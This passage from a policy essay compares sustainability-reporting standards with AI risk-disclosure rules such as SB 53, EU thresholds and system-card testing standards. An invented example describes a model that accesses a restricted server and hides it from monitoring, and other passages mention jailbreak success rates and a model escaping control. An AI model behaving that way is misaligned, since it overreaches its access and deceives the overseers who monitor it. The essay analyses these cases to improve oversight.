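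Incident scores on listed topics fell by an average of 9.2% after publication, while scores on unlisted topics rose by 16.8%. The changes began after 10 to 12 months and then grew. Each was about 1.9 points on RepRisk's 100-point scale, and the percentages differ only because the unlisted scores started lower. The overall incident score therefore hardly moved. Companies seem to have shifted effort from unlisted topics to listed ones, and those that had already faced shareholder pressure over sustainability shifted more.

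The trade-off could partly be a result of arithmetic, because the researchers calculated the unlisted score by subtracting the listed score from the total. But they found supporting evidence in workplace safety violations and carbon emissions. Companies' internal policies also strengthened on listed topics and weakened on the rest.

The same could happen at an AI company, where a small group of safety researchers usually covers many dangers. If the law requires a report on biological weapons and hacking but not on models that manipulate their users, managers have a reason to move researchers off manipulation. Whoever writes the list of required topics should consider what work each new topic will displace.

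### The European cut

The ESRS contain a long list of possible data points, but a company reports those for a given topic only if it judges the topic to be material. Partnership on AI advises companies to disregard any requirement that would produce immaterial information, because unnecessary detail can obscure important information.

The European Commission nevertheless decided that the list was too long. On 3 July 2026, after EU legislators had separately reduced the number of companies covered, it adopted revised standards that cut the mandatory data points by more than 60% and the total by more than 70%, according to Mayer Brown's *European Commission Adopts Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026). It expects each company's reporting costs to fall by more than 30%. If that estimate is about right, costs will fall much less than the number of data points, which suggests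 that much of the expense comes from other work, perhaps deciding what is material.

The Commission kept the double materiality test, as EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026) confirms, but companies now have more freedom in how they apply it. The revised standards cover financial years from 1 January 2027, and EFRAG, which advised the Commission on them, notes that companies may use them a year early. The EU published the original standards in July 2023 and had to remove most of their data points within three years. Designers of AI rules could avoid some of that trouble by starting with fewer data points.

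### Three tests for AI developers

Unlike the materiality tests, SB 53 defines a danger, and most of what a developer must report follows from that definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

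SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than impact materiality. If a chatbot made thousands of lonely teenagers more depressed, GRI would want its developer to report it, but SB 53 would not count it as a catastrophic risk, because the harm would not come from a single incident or arise in one of the three ways the law lists. The law also gives no figure for how probable a risk must be. Large developers set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks, so much still depends on their own assessment.

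Partnership on AI's July 2026 draft covers a much wider range of effects. It is meant for any company that develops or uses AI, and it keeps both materiality tests, leaving companies to use whichever their own rules require. Its four parts follow the usual pattern of sustainability standards:

- **Governance:** who on the board answers for AI, and what information they receive.
- **Strategy:** how AI affects the business, and how the business's use of AI affects people.
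- **Impact, risk and opportunity management:** how the company finds and ranks problems, and which ones go to the board.
- **Metrics and targets:** what the company measures, and what it is aiming for.

The draft includes some pointed questions, such as what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses. It also warns that readers are unlikely to care about long descriptions of internal committees. But it is voluntary and does not name any result that a developer must publish. Partnership on AI concedes that measures of AI's effects are at an early stage and that many of the effects are hard to express in numbers.

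The draft fills a gap, because none of GRI, the ISSB, SASB or the ESRS has a standard on AI. A company that considers AI material under the ESRS must write its own disclosures or fit them into an existing topic. SASB published its final standards in 2018, and software companies' use of AI has changed considerably since then.

A developer must apply the financial test when it files securities documents, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Investors can then sue if the company misleads them about something material. This gives the developer a strong reason to be careful, but only about facts that affect investors. A model's danger to people is material in a securities filing only if it could hurt the company financially, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or a delayed release.

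### What companies report about AI at present

In 2025 Partnership on AI reviewed what 50 large companies, half of them in technology, had disclosed about AI in their formal reports. For the resulting paper, *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell went through more than 200 documents, including securities filings, sustainability reports and AI policies. They recorded whether each company had mentioned a topic and gave companies the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases, so the figures below are generous.

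| Topic | Companies mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Risk of breaking laws and regulations | 84% |
| Cybersecurity breaches and system failures | 80% |
| Effects on privacy and data protection | 68% |
| Bias and discrimination | 64% |
| Effects on jobs | 32% |
| Environmental harm from AI | 30% |
| Effects on national or global security | 6% |

Companies most often mentioned risks to themselves. Allison-Hope and colleagues suspect the companies did this to avoid being accused of failing to disclose something. Many listed a danger such as bias without saying how likely or severe it was, and some of the text looked like boilerplate. Almost everything they reported about AI's effects on people was narrative, with no numbers.

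National security came last, although it is close to the main concern of SB 53. This is partly because the sample included banks, retailers and carmakers, which have little reason to discuss biological weapons. None of the non-technology companies mentioned security effects, but even among technology companies, only 12% did.

Some companies' formal reports mentioned system cards, but none included the cards' findings. The documents investors were reading therefore lacked information about the most serious dangers. Allison-Hope and colleagues leave open whether the findings should remain separate from the formal reports. Summarizing them briefly in the annual filing would take little work, and the mining study suggests that investors would be more likely to notice them there.

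### Four facts about Developer A

Suppose Developer A has annual revenue of $2 billion, which makes it a large developer under SB 53, and has recently filed securities documents. Its managers are deciding whether to report four facts, all invented:

- Before the flagship's release, testers got past its safeguards against weapons questions in six of 200 attempts. Engineers blocked the method the testers had used, and the release went ahead on time.
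- The stronger internal model gave itself access to a restricted server and hid this from the monitoring system. An engineer noticed within an hour, and nobody came to harm.
- The company used two terawatt-hours of electricity last year, roughly as much as 190,000 American homes, at a cost of $150 million.
- A former landlord is suing for $600 million over a cancelled data-centre lease. The company's lawyers put the chance of losing at one in four.

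| Fact | Financial test | Impact test | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed safeguard test | Probably fails, since the repair was cheap | Passes, because others may find another way past | Passes, but the public may see only a summary |
| Internal near-miss | Probably fails | Passes as a potential effect | Officials get a notice if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| Electricity use | Passes, at 7.5% of revenue | Passes | Fails |
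| Lawsuit | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Developer A would have to report all four under double materiality. Under the financial test alone, investors would learn about the electricity and the lease but probably not about either safety problem. Whether an item is material can also change quickly. If the failed test had delayed the release by three months, it would have become financially material, even though the danger to the public would have been the same or smaller.

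### Severe but improbable dangers

Critics of self-assessment worry most about severe but unlikely dangers. A company can decide that such a danger is too remote to report, and outsiders may not know enough to object.

Developer A's near-miss shows how easily this can happen without dishonesty. Suppose managers estimate that the internal model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 20,000 people. The expected toll is two deaths a year, which few people would call immaterial. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If that is $10 billion, their expected loss from the disaster is $1 million a year, while their expected loss from the lawsuit is $150 million. Weighing probability against size, as the Supreme Court recommended, makes the lawsuit 150 times as important to shareholders as the disaster.

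The impact test works better here because it takes the deaths into account. Under GRI and the original ESRS, companies were also supposed to give severity precedence over likelihood when assessing potential harm to human rights. But someone still has to decide whether the danger is real enough to consider at all. No one can calculate the chance of an AI disaster the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire, so it would be hard to refute a manager who chose an estimate of one in ten million over one in 10,000.

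The obvious remedy is a fixed minimum list of what developers must report. If the law required every large developer to report each case in which a model evaded monitoring, Developer A would have to report the near-miss whatever its managers thought of the odds. Readers would no longer need to trust the managers' probability estimate, because the decision to report would not depend on one.

For this to work, the list has to name facts rather than topics. Most of the 50 companies in Partnership on AI's review could have satisfied a requirement to "address cybersecurity risk" with a paragraph of boilerplate. A developer would find it harder to be vague about how many times testers tried to get past a safeguard and how many of those attempts succeeded. The developer should also have to say when it has not run a listed test, or it could avoid reporting bad results by skipping the test.

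Even a good list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. SASB's experts consulted widely and still had no AI topic in 2018, and AI models change much faster than most industries. If Göttsche and colleagues are right, a list also draws effort away from whatever it omits. So a fixed list doesn't fully answer the objection, because the company would still have to judge whether to report a new kind of severe but improbable danger.

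A sensible rule would therefore combine a short list with a general duty to report any other serious danger, judged by its effects on people. The list should include results for internal models and be easy to amend, ideally every year. The developer could also send officials a brief note on any severe risk outside the list that it had dismissed as too unlikely, with its reasons. Developer A might still persuade itself that the near-miss was unimportant, but it would have to explain why to officials who could disagree.

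## Defining measures so that reports can be compared

A rule can specify what companies must report without making their reports comparable. Suppose two mining companies each publish an injury rate of 3. One follows the American convention of counting injuries per 200,000 hours worked, while the other counts them per million hours, so workers at the first company get hurt five times as often. Even with the same denominator, one company might count every injury and the other only those that keep people off work, or their figures might cover different years. A fair comparison requires the same quantity, unit, method, period and denominator.

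The same applies to AI tests. If two developers report how often their models give harmful answers, a reader has to know whether they used the same definition of harmful, tested in the same way, and tested the versions that customers now use. The reader also has to know whether a figure of 2% is a share of answers or of prompts, since the two can be very different when testers send each prompt several times.

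### Twelve mining reports

In *Is sustainability performance comparable?*, Boiral and Henri (2015) tried to rank 12 mining companies by their sustainability performance. All 12 followed the GRI guidelines and claimed one of the two highest levels of compliance, which required them to report on every core indicator or explain why they had not. Two coders sorted the companies' answers, mostly about 2007, under 92 indicators. After nearly two years of work, Boiral and Henri found no indicator that allowed a rigorous comparison.

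Fewer than half of the indicators called only for numbers, so answers to some of the others could not be compared. When asked where workers' right to organise might be at risk, BHP Billiton replied that it fully recognised the right. Companies were also asked what percentage of their workforce had representatives on health and safety committees, and they described the committees without giving a percentage. Only six companies reported anything about shipments of hazardous waste and only four about resettling local people, and the others usually didn't explain the omission. Companies wrote more about their good works. Codelco, for example, spent about 20 pages on projects that included renewable energy and salmon farming.

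The numbers were not much better. Five companies reported their water use like this:

| Company | Figure as published | Millions of cubic metres | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto | 785 billion litres | 785 | Water withdrawn |
| Newmont | 545,295.2 thousand kilolitres | 545 | Water withdrawn |
| Anglo American | 251 million cubic metres | 251 | Water consumed |
| BHP Billiton | 161,670 megalitres | 162 | High-quality water used |
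| AngloGold | 60,231,616 cubic metres | 60 | Fresh water used |

The differences in the last column are a worse problem than the mixed units that Boiral and Henri stress, because units can be converted. A mine that returns water to the river withdraws more than it consumes, and a company that counts only fresh water leaves out any salty or recycled water it uses. The totals also aren't adjusted for how much each company mined. Purchases from local suppliers were similarly hard to compare, because Newmont reported a percentage and Anglo American reported a sum of money for one affiliate. Rio Tinto included Alcan, which it had bought in 2007, in some figures but not in others. Rating firms have to fill such gaps with their own estimates, which helps explain why they often disagree.

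This was a small study of old reports, and Boiral and Henri judged them strictly. They suggest three possible explanations: companies lacked practice and tighter standards would help, managers preferred figures that nobody could compare, or sustainability is too elusive to measure. Greenhouse gases are a good test of the last explanation because they have long had a detailed measurement standard.

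### What the GHG Protocol fixed

The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of companies, published the corporate standard of the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol in 2001. It explains how a company can use records it already keeps to calculate its emissions in a single unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The company multiplies the amount of each fuel it burned by an emission factor, which for diesel is about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre. It converts other gases according to how much they warm the planet over a century compared with carbon dioxide. The standard also separates direct emissions from those elsewhere in the value chain, so that readers don't confuse them.

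As a result, a brewery and an airline can report on the same scale, and the British companies in Grewal's study could see how they ranked.

The figures still vary with the method. Successive reports from the UN's climate panel put the warming effect of a tonne of methane at 25 and then 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a gas producer that leaked 1,000 tonnes could report 25,000 or 28,000 depending on which it used. The difference can be larger for electricity. A company that buys 100,000 megawatt-hours from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour can report 40,000 tonnes using the grid average, or zero if it has also bought enough renewable energy certificates. Since 2015 the Protocol has generally required companies in this position to publish both figures. Figures for suppliers are even less reliable, because companies often estimate them from industry averages. In the mining study,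 most companies' answers on these other indirect emissions did not meet the GRI specification, even though the Protocol had been available for years.

Judging by greenhouse gas reporting, Boiral and Henri's most pessimistic explanation seems too pessimistic, at least for things that have a physical unit. Danger from AI has no such unit, but developers could still copy the rule on electricity and publish both figures when there are two defensible ways to measure something.

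### How AI reports differ

AI developers don't agree on what to call the parts of a report. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section headings in the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Almost all of these documents came from Hugging Face, so the count is weak evidence of how much frontier developers differ from one another.

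Mamirov and colleagues propose a common core of 20 to 30 machine-readable fields. Different headings for the same information can be reconciled later, a bit like converting litres to cubic metres, and the researchers could group the variants with a program that matched similar names. But a program can't supply test conditions that the developer never published.

Those conditions are usually missing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled a database of about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the database lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outsider both tested the same model on the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the outsiders supplied about 17% of the basic settings on average and the developers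 supplied none. Different organisations reported the same metric in only 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, and developers may have published some settings that the database missed. Most of the tests were also unrelated to dangerous abilities.

The newest system cards are no easier to compare. After a week of major releases, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) observed in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things and, even when they report the same benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings.

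These choices can change the result a great deal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison of two methods for getting past a model's safeguards. One method seemed to work on 89% of harmful requests and the other on 31%, but the first figure was based on the best of 392 answers to each request and the second on a single answer.

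The type of prompt also affects the result. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one model for stereotypes about Christian and Muslim men and women. When they asked it to continue a story, stereotyped words appeared more than 5% of the time for all four groups, enough for a typical audit to flag, but the rate stayed under 5% for all four when they asked for a memo from a personnel department. An auditor who tried only one kind of prompt could have honestly reported either result.

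A test's answer format can hide progress in a dangerous skill. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave a score of 59% on a test of practical virology, the same as its predecessor, o1. The models had to pick one correct answer from a list. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that when the test's designers required models to find every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

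Giving a model tools, or more time to work, usually raises its score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) cites research in which one such improvement raised a model's performance as much as making it considerably larger. Safeguards tend to lower scores because the model refuses to answer, so a low score may reflect only those refusals. However, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests.

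Graders may make different mistakes on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply with harmful requests half the time. An automated grader that judges 80% of each model's answers correctly could still report compliance rates of 46% for one model and 60% for the other, if it misses more harmful answers from the first and raises more false alarms about the second.

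A score also means little without a human baseline, the score that people with known qualifications get on the same test. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

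Finally, many tests are short. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a biological weapons test with 33 questions, so each question was worth three percentage points. If those questions are a random sample of the knowledge that matters, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points.

### Reporting standards for dangerous-capability tests

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, covers most of these differences. They drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability and has 28 criteria in six groups:

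| Group | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The danger and kind of attacker the test concerns; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key. For open-ended tests, also who or what graded the answers, how, and how far graders agreed (three criteria for human graders and three for automated ones) |
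| Elicitation, or getting the model to do its best (3) | The version tested; which safeguards were on and how hard testers tried to get past them; the prompts, tools, attempts and computing limits |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; margins of error and the number of runs; results under other conditions, such as with fewer safeguards |
| Baseline (5) | The number of people tested and their qualifications; their scores; their time, resources and incentives. Without a human baseline, the reason and some other point of comparison |
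| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk; what evidence would have changed it; how performance might improve soon; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

A report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. For example, it gets half a point for giving a margin of error and the full point if it also gives the number of runs. Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing points if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

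McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer can meet the standard with a badly designed test, because STREAM covers only the reporting. It also cannot reveal tests that the developer left out of the report. Perhaps the most important difference from the GHG Protocol is that STREAM does not prescribe a method. A developer that allows one attempt and a rival that allows ten can both earn full marks. Their scores would still not be comparable, though readers would at least know this.

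Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria they scored, but the documentation of individual tests met a smaller share. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for another test on biological risk. The Claude report met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19 for its own.

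No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Some of these omissions would be easy to fix, since a developer can black out the name of a virus and still show how hard a question is. The three reports came out before STREAM. The scorers had helped to write the standard, although they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They chose these reports for being already among the most detailed, so other developers' reports were probably worse.

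Official guidance is at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US government's standards agency, invited comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published its own guide in July. That guide excludes tests of safeguards and leaves the problems specific to testing agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, to other documents. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), posted on November 24, NIST asked for comments on a draft about uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. STREAM covers neither uplift studies nor safeguard tests.

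*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, set reproducibility standards for papers that claim, for example, that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards are adequate. The standards would apply to research papers, but a company could still publish a system card on its website without a conference's approval.

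### Two developers and the same thousand prompts

The number of attempts per prompt can reverse a ranking. Suppose Developer A and Developer B test their flagship models on the same 1,000 harmful prompts. Developer A sends each prompt once, gets 20 harmful answers and reports a failure rate of 2%. Developer B sends each prompt ten times and counts a prompt as a failure if any of the ten answers is harmful. It counts 50 failures and reports 5%. A customer who read both system cards would probably choose Developer A.

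If attempts are independent and all prompts are equally hard, a model that fails with probability *p* on one attempt will fail at least once in *K* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Developer B's rate of 5% over ten attempts means that *p* is about 0.5%. Developer A's model has a 2% failure rate on one attempt, so over ten attempts it would fail at least once on about 18% of the prompts (1 − 0.98^10). Developer B's model is therefore safer by a factor of almost four.

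Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. With 20 failures in 1,000 prompts, Developer A's true failure rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1% for one attempt, which implies a rate between 12% and 27% over ten attempts.

The assumption that prompts are equally hard matters much more. Each row of this table is consistent with Developer A's reported 2%:

| Which prompts cause Developer A's failures | Failure rate over ten attempts |
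|---|---|
| All 1,000, each failing 2% of the time | 18% |
| 100 prompts, each failing 20% of the time | 9% |
| 40 prompts, each failing half the time | 4% |
| 20 prompts, each failing every time | 2% |

Developer A does better than Developer B over ten attempts if fewer than about 50 prompts cause all of A's failures. Developer B's figure is just as ambiguous. Its rate for one attempt could be as low as 0.5%, or as high as 5% if the same 50 prompts fail every time. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with 100 prompts. Under most settings, a model complied with about 20% of them on a single attempt. Some settings did not change that average but spread the successes over more prompts, and the success rate over 49 attempts rose sharply.

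Attempts may not be independent either. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, nine more attempts will not change the result. If testers rewrite the prompt after each refusal, as a determined attacker would, later attempts may succeed more often than the first, and Developer A's rate could exceed 18%.

Repeated attempts also magnify grading errors. Suppose Developer B's automated grader wrongly marks one in 200 harmless answers as harmful. With ten attempts per prompt, the reported failure rate would be about 5% even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

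Developer B could clear up much of this by publishing, from its existing records, how many prompts failed on the first attempt. Developer A would have to run nine more attempts per prompt, which takes little extra work with an automated grader. Regulators could require both rates instead of choosing between them, as the GHG Protocol requires two figures for electricity. Both are useful, because the rate for one attempt better reflects what ordinary users will run into and the rate for ten better reflects what a persistent attacker can get.

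### Tests that age and tests that leak

Developers have two good objections to fixed measures. The first is that AI tests go out of date quickly. Campsie and colleagues note that models are clustering near the top of several familiar benchmarks, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Reed and colleagues suspect that o1 and o3 received identical virology scores for a similar reason, since the easier format may have left no room for improvement. A law that named a particular test could soon require every developer to publish the same uninformative score.

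The other objection is that companies train towards a test they know. Developer A could add the 1,000 prompts to its training material and cut its failure rate to zero, while the model still answered the same requests when they were worded differently. Readers would have trouble detecting this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

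However, if each developer can choose new tests for every release, nobody can tell whether models are becoming safer, and developers can pick tests that suit them. The objections apply mainly to fixed test questions, and much less to fixed rules for counting, which are what made greenhouse gas reports comparable. The climate panel has revised its figure for methane's warming effect more than once, but companies still report in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

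A sensible standard would therefore keep a small core stable for several years and change the rest. For each listed danger, the core could consist of:

- the failure rate or score for one attempt and for ten
- the result with safeguards on and with safeguards off
- the grader's error rate on that model, checked against human experts
- a human baseline, or the reason there is none
- the margin of error, the exact model version and the date

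The questions would be in the part that changes. An outside body could keep them secret and replace some of them every year, so that developers could not train on them. NIST already does something like this in a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, although it is starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). However, outside researchers cannot check whether secret questions are any good. Publishing questions once they are retired would help, except where the questions are themselves dangerous.

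New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so someone also has to work out how scores on the two sets compare. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe a statistical method for NIST that estimates each question's difficulty, which NIST illustrates with results from 22 frontier models. A simpler way is to run the old model on the new questions. Suppose Developer A's flagship failed on 2% of last year's questions, and its successor fails on 4% of this year's. If the old flagship fails on 6% of this year's questions, the successor is a third less likely to fail on them, even though the reported failure rate has doubled.

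## Setting which companies, models and activities are covered

The reporting boundary determines what a company's measures apply to, however good those measures are. An airline could measure its offices' electricity use perfectly and publish nothing about the fuel its planes burn. Greenhouse gas reporting provides good evidence that companies leave out much of what they don't directly control, and that they can move emissions from places that must report to places that needn't.

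### Scopes 1, 2 and 3

The GHG Protocol divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as boilers and lorries. Scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity and other energy it buys. Scope 3 is all other emissions along the value chain, from making the steel a carmaker buys to burning petrol in the cars it sells. Scope 3 has 15 categories, each with a minimum boundary. For business travel, a company must count emissions from the fuel that airlines burn to carry its staff, but may leave out emissions from building the planes.

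Scope 3 is usually the largest category, accounting for over 80% of emissions in most American and Chinese industries, according to research cited in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaaßen and Stoll, 2021). Companies have also had the most freedom in reporting it. When the paper was written, GRI did not require full scope 3 figures, and SASB asked only for scope 1 figures, in 22 of its 77 industries. Under a rule like SASB's, a company that closes its own data centre and rents servers instead can report lower emissions even if the servers use just as much power.

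### What 56 technology companies left out

Klaaßen and Stoll examined 22 software and services companies and 34 hardware makers, all large listed companies that had answered CDP's questionnaire in 2019. They looked for three kinds of error in the companies' figures for scope 3 emissions. The simplest was inconsistent reporting, where a company gave CDP a higher figure than it published in its own reports. Klaaßen and Stoll counted the difference as omitted emissions.

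They called a boundary incomplete if a company's figure for a category covered less than the Protocol's minimum, for example only direct suppliers, and replaced the figure with an estimate based on the median for similar companies. If a company gave no figure for a category, they treated it as an excluded activity and estimated the emissions in the same way, unless the company had stated that it had none. They still made an estimate if the company said that the emissions were small or that data were unavailable.

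The companies' own reports showed 360 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The corrected total was 751 million, so the reports had left out about half. The table gives the size of each correction as a percentage of what the companies had published:

| Source of the omission | Software and services | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent reporting | 60% | 31% |
| Incomplete boundaries | 19% | 24% |
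| Excluded activities | 20% | 55% |
| Total | 99% | 110% |

The software companies' largest omission was therefore emissions they had already calculated and disclosed to CDP, which shares the full answers only with the investors who support it. Requiring the same figure in both places would have fixed this. Companies also excluded activities, often important ones, and this is harder to fix. Of the 56 companies, 43% gave no figure for the use of their products and 30% gave none for the goods and services they bought.

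The corrected total is an estimate, and the method tends to inflate it. Klaaßen and Stoll raised incomplete figures that were below the median for similar companies but never lowered those above it. The total also counts some emissions twice, because the electricity that runs a server is in scope 3 for its maker and scope 2 for its owner. But the omissions varied so much that the published figures could not be used to compare companies. Correction raised one company's figure by 0.06% and another's 185-fold, while the gap for Microsoft, Google and Apple was below 20%. Following a voluntary standard did not reliably help, since software companies that followed GRI's typically omitted more than the others.

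AI developers could make the same three errors. A developer might give officials a more worrying account than it puts in its system card, test a model without the tools its customers use, or leave out a model that only its staff use. Klaaßen and Stoll's strict treatment of blanks suggests a remedy for the third error, which is to require developers to list every model above the threshold and give a reason wherever they report nothing.

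### Power plants above and below a threshold

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which began in 2010, applies to facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Power plants of all sizes already had to report key environmental data, but the programme made the large plants' emissions much easier to find and compare.

Yang, Muller and Liang studied how mandatory emissions disclosure affected power plants, first in a working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, and later in an accounting journal. The carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity fell by about 7% at covered plants. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), adds that the data ran from 2004 to 2018 and that emissions fell by 10% at plants owned by publicly traded companies. The researchers attribute the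 larger fall to shareholder pressure.

But companies that owned both covered and exempt plants appear to have shifted production to the exempt ones, where emission rates rose by 25% to 56%. According to the NBER summary, this partly offset the improvement. In the published version of the study, Yang and colleagues found that the reduction did not hold at the level of the whole company.

Suppose, for example, that a company owns one covered plant that emits 100,000 tonnes a year and two exempt plants that emit 14,000 tonnes each. After the rule takes effect, the covered plant's emissions fall to 93,000 tonnes, and each exempt plant's rise to 17,500. The public sees a 7% cut, but the company's total emissions are still 128,000 tonnes.

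The 7% figure is a poor guide to how much the programme reduced pollution, because there was no clear reduction across whole companies. The programme may still have achieved a small reduction that was hard to detect. SASB's lists seem to have moved companies' effort from unlisted topics to listed ones, and under this programme companies similarly moved pollution from covered plants to exempt ones. A rule could prevent much of this shifting, while still exempting small independent plants, by requiring any company with a covered plant to report the total for all its plants.

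### The thresholds in the AI laws

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois now use the same two thresholds. The EU's rules for these models have no revenue test, and their main computing threshold is ten times lower.

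| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 for models presumed to pose systemic risk; about 10^23 for basic duties |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the fullest duties | None |
| Later training by the same developer | Counts towards the total | Counts towards the total |
| Dangerous models below the threshold | Outside the law | The Commission can designate them |

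According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the EU's main threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model is not among the most capable and should be exempt. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

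The revenue threshold leaves out some companies that could easily afford to comply. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, spends most of it on training, and has nothing to sell yet. It counts as a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a brief transparency report if it releases the model. It does not have to publish a safety framework or tell officials about the risks of internal use. New York's original bill would have treated it differently, because the test was whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training frontier models (Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). A 2026 amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue (Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with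 California Law*).

### Modified, combined and smaller models

All three American laws count the computation used in later training, as well as in the original run, toward their thresholds. If Developer A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 to make it better at science, the model crosses the threshold. This is sensible because later training can add dangerous abilities. Developers must also publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model already on the market. Large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, so they have some control over when they must report.

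The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a company that adds a little training to a rival's model probably isn't one. In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, it has to document only its changes.

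None of the American laws adds up computing power across models. Suppose a company trains one model to plan, another to write code and a third to check the results, using 4 × 10^25 operations for each, and sells them as a single system. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but none of the three counts as a frontier model under those laws. The EU threshold would cover each of the three models. However, the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the EU's Code of Practice applies to models and not to AI systems, and the danger may come from combining the models.

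Developers can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, which is called distillation. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability even if its own training uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. New York's original bill covered distilled models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million, but the final law and the other two American laws do not cover them. In the EU, the Commission could still designate such a model, but only after someone recognized that it was dangerous.

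The power-plant study suggests that some developers might deliberately stay below a threshold. There is no comparable study of AI developers, and most of them probably wouldn't give up a better model to avoid writing a report. They have other reasons to distil and combine models, mainly that small models are cheaper to run. But whatever the developer's motives, an exempt model can be as dangerous as a covered one.

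### Models that only the developer uses

Developers often use a model themselves well before releasing it. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also used more recent models internally first. Some models may never be released. The internal use that causes most concern is building the next generation of AI, because a model that helps design its successors could speed up progress and leave people less able to understand or control the results.

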